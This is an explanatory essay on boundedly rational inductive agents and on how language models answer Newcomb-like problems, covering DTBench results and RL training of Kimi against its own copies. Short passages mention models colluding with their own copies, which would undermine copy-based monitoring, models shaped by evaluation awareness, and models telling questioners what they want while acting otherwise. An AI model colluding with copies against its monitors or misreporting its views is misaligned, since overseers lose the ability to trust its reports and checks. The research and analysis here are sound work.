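A simple approach would be to extend the law of effect from actions to whole strategies, by trying several and keeping the one that has earned the most. But this can favor a worse strategy if it gets easier tests. Suppose the options are numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One strategy always picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above 0.5, if there is one. If the agent tries the first strategy when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the second earns 0.6 and the first only 0.4, even though the first is the better strategy.

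Testing strategies at random times would remove this bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that doesn't depend on randomness. They instead require a forecast from each strategy. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option for each round and a promise, which is the reward the agent should expect from that option. When the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the first strategy's promise can be 0.9, while the second's can only be 0.6. The agent also makes its own estimate of its reward in each round.

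A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does so infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests, and it must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

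An agent is a BRIA relative to a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. An agent could easily meet either condition alone while choosing arbitrarily, since it would never overestimate if it always estimated 0 and would never reject a hypothesis if it always estimated 1.

Together, the conditions determine how the agent behaves in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.5. Every test of it pays exactly 0.5, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5, and to avoid overestimating it must earn at least 0.5 on average. Option B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take A in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The contradiction doesn't arise, because the argument never uses what B would have paid.

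### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money, and each round works as follows:

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
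4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. For example, the i-th hypothesis on the list might get 1/(n × i²) in round n.

With this formula, the allowances in round n add up to about 1.64/n, which shrinks towards zero. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so each hypothesis eventually receives as much money as it could need.

Suppose that each round the agent can take either a fresh random binary digit, worth 0.5 on average, or a certain 0.6. An overoptimistic hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9, while an accurate one recommends the certain payment and promises 0.6. To keep the example short, let both start with a wealth of 10, although in the actual construction they start with nothing. The overoptimistic hypothesis wins at first, but each time it pays 0.9 and gets back 0.5 on average, for an average loss of 0.4. After about 24 wins it has less than 0.6 left, and the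 accurate hypothesis outbids it. The accurate hypothesis gets back the 0.6 it pays each time, so it never runs out of money.

The allowance lets the reckless hypothesis win again occasionally, but the hypothesis loses at least 0.1 on average with each win. Even at the top of the list, it would collect only about 14 in allowances over a million rounds, and it would win fewer than 250 of those rounds on average.

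The same accounting shows why the auction meets both conditions. Whenever the agent overestimates its reward, the winning hypothesis loses that amount. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. After a million rounds, the total allowance is about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.000024 per round on average.

As for coverage, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, its wealth must have limited its bid, so it has less than 1 left. But its allowances add up to infinity, so it must have lost nearly all of that money in the rounds it won, which are its tests. A rejected hypothesis also cannot go untested forever, because its wealth would eventually pass 1 and it could then bid its full promise.

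The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses, which can be added gradually so that only finitely many are active at once. If all the hypotheses run within some time limit, the auction exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Every BRIA must exceed the limit if it keeps facing choices between more than one option with an estimate below 1. If a BRIA ran within the limit, so could a hypothesis that computes the agent's choice, recommends a different option and promises 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, so it would not be a BRIA.

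### What a BRIA is sure to earn

Two theorems in the paper give lower bounds on a BRIA's reward. If taking some option always yields at least a certain reward, and both the option and that amount are easy to compute, a BRIA's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. The proof is the same as for the Simplified Adversarial Offer, with a hypothesis that promises exactly the guaranteed amount.

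The other theorem covers payoffs that only look random. It applies when no method the agent has the computing power to run can pick out rounds in which the average payoff differs from the expected one. In the long run, a BRIA then earns at least the expected payoff. For example, each round might offer a choice between a new, distant digit of π, worth 0.5 on average, and a guaranteed payment, which is 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half. A BRIA learns to take the digit over 0.3 but not over 0.7, so it averages 0.6.

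The first theorem also implies that BRIAs one-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is always right. If a hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises $1,000,000, that promise is met on every test, so the agent's average winnings must approach $1,000,000. Two-boxing pays only $1,000, so the agent can't do it often. If the predictor is 90% accurate and its errors look random, the agent must average at least $900,000, which again rules out frequent two-boxing. BRIAs generally act as EDT recommends, although they don't have to calculate conditional expected utilities. Oesterheld and colleagues say they know of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign the probabilities EDT needs in such cases.

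The argument requires the predictor to predict the agent's actual choice. If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, a hypothesis that recommends two-boxing only in response to a random signal hidden from the predictor can outbid the hypotheses that recommend one-boxing and still deliver the reward it promises. One-boxing then breaks down much as it did for the value-based learners.

### The dispute over regret

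The main rival standard is regret minimisation. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by following another rule, if the payoffs on offer had stayed the same. Researchers usually compare the agent with the best of a set of "experts", and require its average regret per round to shrink to zero. In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Oesterheld called this a compelling criterion that too few people in his field know about. He gave the example of a novice who gets chess advice from ten people, one of them a grandmaster. If the novice learns sensibly, they should eventually do at least as well as if they had always followed the grandmaster.

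The difficulty with regret is that it is calculated with the payoffs held fixed. An agent that always takes A in the Simplified Adversarial Offer gets 0.5 every time, but B would have given it 1, so its regret is 0.5 per round. No deterministic agent can reduce its regret to zero in this problem. An agent that flips a coin can, if the result is hidden from whatever sets the payoffs, because B then contains 1 half the time and both options are worth 0.5 on average.

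Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first.

| Probability of choosing the first option | First option pays | Second option pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
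| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent gets the most reward by always choosing the first option, but it has no regret only if it never chooses it. A learner that minimises regret therefore ends up with a third of the reward it could have had.

A causal decision theorist may not find this example convincing, since CDT recommends holding the payoffs fixed once the options are available. Another of their examples, in which both options pay 1/4 + p/2, is harder to dismiss. The agent has no regret whatever it does, although it earns 0.75 by always choosing the first option and 0.25 by never choosing it. Oesterheld said on AXRP that the problem arises because regret minimisation evaluates the actions an agent takes and not the probabilities with which it takes them.

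The case for regret minimisation is stronger in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise in a way that others can't predict. An adversary would need the agent's source code, the exact state of the machine and any random input, such as a video stream, to predict its choice. They still object on philosophical grounds, because they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on a fact about the world that might not hold. That seems fair, but the concession also weakens their own result on Newcomb's problem, because hidden randomness lets two-boxing hypotheses win the auction.

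### Why logical induction is not enough

The auction is closely related to a method in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the criterion is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that meets this criterion learns, for example, to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant decimal digit of π being 7, if the digits are hard to predict.

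An agent could take its probabilities from such a reasoner and choose the option with the highest expected utility. But its false beliefs about options it doesn't take may never be corrected. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and believes that it would get nothing if it took the $10. It takes the $5 every time. Traders can't profit from correcting the belief, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 never pays out. A BRIA would not get stuck in this way. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises a reward of $10 would promise more than the BRIA expects from taking the $5 in every round. The BRIA would therefore have to test the hypothesis, and would find that it does get $10.

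As Oesterheld explained on AXRP, a decision-maker can test a hypothesis only by following its advice, which may be bad. If someone tells you to exercise more and you ignore them, you never find out whether they were right. A market, by contrast, can test a new trader by giving it a few cents, which hardly changes prices. A BRIA must therefore keep testing bad hypotheses forever, though less and less often. Its choices settle down only in the sense that the share of unusual ones shrinks to zero.

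The auction, however, takes much less computation to run. Each round, it only has to find the highest bid, while a logical inductor has to find prices for many statements at once so that its traders make almost no profit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm impractical.

### When two BRIAs play each other

The theory also applies to games, because it allows payoffs to depend on the agent's choices. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two BRIAs that play the same game in every round, each trying to maximise only its reward for that round. They prove a folk theorem, a result that a very wide range of outcomes is possible. For any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will, in the long run, play as close to that mixture as you like. Conversely, a BRIA's long-run average reward is never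 less than it could guarantee itself by a fixed action, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Dividing these payoffs by 4 brings them into the required range. Each player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Suppose both players always estimate 2.8 and cooperate together in 98% of rounds. Those rounds alone contribute 2.94 to each player's average, so neither overestimates.

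The other 2% of rounds are for testing. One player tries an action, and the other responds with whatever is worst for the first player, which in this game is always defection. A hypothesis that promises 4 for defecting gets 1 on each test, so its record drops by 3 each time and the agent can justifiably reject it. Defecting would have earned the promised 4 in the other 98% of rounds, but the agents never test the hypothesis there.

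This proof shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but the arrangement is contrived. The arrangement would discredit even an accurate hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 2.9, because the hypothesis would get 0 on every test, although cooperating yields 3 in 98 rounds out of 100. The criterion allows this because it doesn't restrict which rounds an agent uses as tests.

The theorem also means that the theory predicts little about what agents will do. Two BRIAs could cooperate nearly always, defect nearly always, or take turns exploiting each other for an average payoff of 2. The paper concludes that the theory justifies playing a Nash equilibrium, but the folk theorem allows many other outcomes. Oesterheld said on AXRP that different versions of the paper contain different results, and that he was still unsure which conclusion was right.

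He is more confident about exact copies. If two identical auctions play each other, a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins in both and gets 1, while one that recommends cooperating gets 3, so cooperation prevails. If the agents differ, a hypothesis in one of them might defect only when, say, a certain pixel on a wall has a certain value. If the other agent's choices are unrelated to that pixel, the hypothesis earns more by defecting, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, though he noted that their hypotheses were simple and included no attempt to coordinate across agents. He did not know whether cooperation could arise unless the agents were tuned to be nearly exact copies.

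Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, derive cooperation between copies in a different way. Their agents use a single model to predict both the world and their own actions. When such an agent considers cooperating, it treats this as evidence about what similar agents will do, as EDT recommends. The most general version of the theory can't run on any computer, and the agents' predictions of one another are consistent only because they all use the same idealised oracle.

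These agents can also get stuck on a bad policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs make it look best. For instance, an agent might be convinced that departing from the policy would be a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards, so it never departs and never learns otherwise. A BRIA avoids this problem because it has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than its own estimate, unless its tests are as unrepresentative as those in the folk theorem.

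### Only in the long run, and only for now

All these guarantees concern the limit of infinitely many rounds, so a BRIA could do badly for any finite number of them. Oesterheld said on AXRP that its speed of learning depends on how soon a good hypothesis gets money to bid with and on how much money goes to bad ones. Larger allowances let good hypotheses bid sooner but also fund more bad decisions. Because a BRIA never stops testing hypotheses, it will occasionally follow even a disastrous one. This does little harm when each round is separate and the worst reward is 0, but it would matter a great deal if a single mistake could do permanent damage.

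The theory also doesn't account for a decision's effect on later rewards. If taking a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers the agent's rewards for the next thousand rounds, a BRIA learns to take the blue box. Oesterheld suggested two ways around this. When a task divides into separate episodes, the agent can treat each episode as one decision and choose a whole plan for it. Otherwise, hypotheses could promise a discounted sum of future rewards, and the auction would pay the winner as those rewards arrived. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. One complication is that another hypothesis may win the auction at step fifty of a good hundred-step plan and ruin it, so the hypothesis proposing the plan has to promise less from the start.

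## How language models reason about Newcomb-like problems

Language models learn from human writing, including arguments about Newcomb's problem. Unlike simpler learners, they can explain what EDT and CDT recommend and say which they favour. Researchers can therefore measure whether a model reasons correctly about what a theory recommends, which theory it favours when asked, and how it acts when its choices earn rewards. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first two.

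Newcomb questions for language models go back at least to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Such questions don't always test decision theory. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a set labelled "one-box-tendency", whose instructions link one-boxing with trust in predictive systems and two-boxing with scepticism about them. But a causal decision theorist can trust the predictor completely and still take both boxes, so the answers may only reflect a model's trust in predictors.

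### Asking models directly

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, reports how nine models, with web search off, answered the question "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, though Mistral's model did so only after being told it had to choose.

Philosophers, by contrast, favoured two boxes over one by 39% to 31% in a 2020 survey, and the decision theorists among them did so by 73% to 20%. But in a 2013 survey of the online rationalist community around the forum LessWrong, 63% favoured one box and 7% two. Models were probably trained on plenty of text from both groups, so we can't tell from their answers whether they are reasoning or imitating.

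The prompt gave no payoffs and no accuracy for the predictor, so the models had to supply these from memory. The writer's pilot tests also suggested that models cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma less readily than they one-box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems are structurally similar. Perhaps some models reproduce the popular answer to Newcomb's problem without applying a general principle. There is also reason to distrust any agent's answer to Newcomb's problem, because an agent facing a mediocre predictor does better by saying it will take one box and then taking both.

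An informal test in early 2026 got the same result from seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The tester asked each model for its "personal" answer, then asked whether that answer would change if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 and two-boxing $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01, so EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes.

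Only the DeepSeek and Kimi models switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 calculated roughly these two figures and still took one box, which neither theory supports at that accuracy. Claude compared $1,001 with $1,000, in effect treating the predictor as perfect. That reading is defensible because the tester hadn't specified the accuracy, and one-boxing is worth more if the accuracy is above about 99.95%.

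This test had other weaknesses. The tester asked only a few times and put the follow-up questions in the same conversation, where each model could see its earlier answers. Confidence levels changed when the tester repeated the questions. The word "personal" may also have affected the answers, since Qwen's model refused to give a personal answer the second time.

### Better reasoners favour EDT

DTBench, a question set that Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024, measures knowledge and preference separately. Its capability questions have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, while its attitude questions ask for the model's own choice or opinion.

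Anthropic ran it on several Claude models for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The models that did better on the capability questions also chose EDT's answers more often on the attitude questions. Both scores rose when a model could use more computation per answer. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, describes a nearly perfect trend in that card's results too.

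Anthropic has a practical interest in how models reason about these problems, because models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which would make it riskier to use one copy to monitor another. Such models might also be easier for other agents to cooperate with.

DTBench's developers have since reported a correlation between capability and preference for EDT of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and about 0.8 across all companies. But for Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the preference as well as capability does. Anything Anthropic changed steadily from one model to the next, such as the training data, could therefore produce the same pattern.

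The effect of extra computation is better evidence that reasoning plays a part, because a model's training is the same at every effort setting. But the developers also looked at effort and found the results too noisy to learn much from.

Nobody knows the cause, but people have suggested several explanations. Anthropic may train on more text from LessWrong, or on text influenced by it, and other companies may then train on Claude's output. Training on cooperative tasks with several agents may make models more likely to give EDT's answers. Models may be giving the answer that their developer or questioner seems to want. Or the arguments for one-boxing may be better, and stronger models may evaluate them more accurately.

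Deference to philosophers probably has some effect on models' answers. One commenter on the developers' results reported that Fable 5 took both boxes under a default prompt, but one box when asked to set aside what most philosophers think. If that report is accurate, the unanimity of the informal surveys may depend on how the testers phrased the question.

### EDT or functional decision theory?

DTBench has no separate label for functional decision theory, which agrees with EDT on most of the benchmark's questions. A model's preference for one theory can therefore look like a preference for the other.

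Anthropic found that Mythos 5, at its highest effort setting, mentioned functional decision theory in most of its transcripts. In 102 of them, the model worked out what that theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 cases it concluded that the recommendation matched EDT's, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that the recommendation matched CDT's rather than EDT's, and it followed the recommendation in 10.

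Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards functional decision theory. That is plausible, but only 12 transcripts distinguish between the two explanations, and Anthropic relied on the model's own view of what the theory recommends. Anthropic excerpts only one of these transcripts, in which the model identified the problem's source paper and inferred the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated may have influenced the model.

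The evidence from Opus 4.7 fits this explanation less well. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the benchmark's developers sorted 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. On 13, functional decision theory recommends the same answer as EDT, so a preference for it can't explain the disagreement. One of the 13 resembles the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a gene tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Critics often say that EDT forbids smoking here, but its defenders reply that once you have noticed your urge to smoke, acting on it tells you nothing more about your genes. On the developer's reading, both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining.

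Only two of the 17 questions clearly separate ordinary EDT from functional and "updateless" theories, which recommend the policy that looked best before the agent learned its situation. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who can predict your behaviour will rescue you from the desert only if you will pay when you reach town. Once you are in town, paying is no longer evidence that you will be rescued, so ordinary EDT recommends keeping the money, while updateless theories recommend paying. The developers tentatively plan to add more questions of this kind.

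### Training a model against its own copies

The models' choices had no consequences in any of these tests. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment that rewarded a model for its choices. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player was another instance of Kimi with the same prompt. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner" or "defect". One was about two market stallholders setting prices, and another was a request for a haiku, with payoffs that depended on whether the haiku mentioned a river.

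In half the prompts, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability p, and the copies draw their actions separately. Cooperating then earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p. The average for each copy is

p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p.

Both copies therefore do best if they always cooperate. But at any fixed p, defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating.

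The training method rewards this advantage of defecting and ignores the benefit of a higher p. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, each defector scores 16/15, or about 1.07, and each cooperator scores −1/15, or about −0.07. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, so none is above average and training doesn't reinforce cooperation. Kimi is thus in much the same position as the value-based learners that end up two-boxing.

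In the other 16 prompts, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2. If each copy cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 10p on average, and each copy's overall average is 9p − 8p². This is highest when the copies cooperate about 56% of the time, which earns each of them about 2.53, compared with 1 for always cooperating. The average falls below 1 only when they cooperate less than an eighth of the time. Some defection is therefore good for both copies, so a model could have reasons to defect that have nothing to do with CDT.

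These payoffs also limit a remedy that the experimenters propose, which is to have the model follow whichever policy it would want all its copies to follow. They argue that such a model would always cooperate in their set-up, so there would be no defection to reinforce. That is true only for the prompts in which a lone defector gets 2. They say the model would need to randomise if that payoff were 4, but half their own prompts already create that need.

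### How far the effect spread

Training converged after 70 steps. Defection was the expected result of this kind of training, and the experimenters were more interested in whether Kimi's opinions would change too. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On 130 of DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net change equal to about 32% of the answers that had favoured EDT alone. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes 18 times out of 20, up from none before training.

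Most of the change on DTBench came from concrete cases. Of the 24 answers that moved to CDT, only 3 were to abstract questions, as were both answers that moved to EDT. The evidence that Kimi's view of the theory itself changed therefore comes mainly from the open-ended question. The experimenters also asked Kimi one benchmark question, about which theory it preferred, nearly 1,000 times before training and again afterwards. The share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%.

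Kimi's new opinion was not very stable. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples, both before and after training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

The experimenters compared Kimi before and after training but describe no control run, such as training on the same prompts with rewards for cooperating. So some of the shift could come from something other than the reward for defecting, such as the wording of the prompts. Four of the 32 prompts state that the model's choice has no direct effect on the other copy's choice, which is what a causal theorist would emphasise. General damage to the model's reasoning is a less likely explanation, because its capability score on DTBench barely changed.

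It is also uncertain whether EDT recommends cooperating in these games. Let a be the probability that the copy cooperates if you cooperate, and b the probability that it cooperates if you defect. With the smaller payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if a exceeds b by more than one half. An agent certain that its copy will match its choice meets this condition, but an agent that knows its own p exactly does not, because its action gives it no further evidence about what the copy will do. As the experimenters point out, an agent that considers every value of p equally likely should also defect. Cooperating raises its estimate of p to two thirds and defecting lowers it to one third, so the gap is only one third.

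Training on the same game would not push a model towards defection if both copies got the same random draws, an option that a commenter on Redwood Research's blog mentions. With the smaller payoffs, rewarding both copies for their combined score would also avoid pushing the model towards defection, since each cooperator adds 1 to the total whatever the other copy does. AI companies may reward models in a similar way when they train them to work in teams.

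The experimenters think companies are very unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training could also push models towards CDT, but the effect might be much weaker, and companies might easily override it with other training.

So far, the trend among released models is away from CDT. In the same experiment's open-ended test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. One of DTBench's developers takes the benchmark's trend as evidence that companies are not yet doing much of the training that would favour CDT. Models may instead have learned to act on CDT when rewards are at stake while endorsing other theories in discussion. DTBench can't rule this out, because it doesn't reward or penalise models for their answers.
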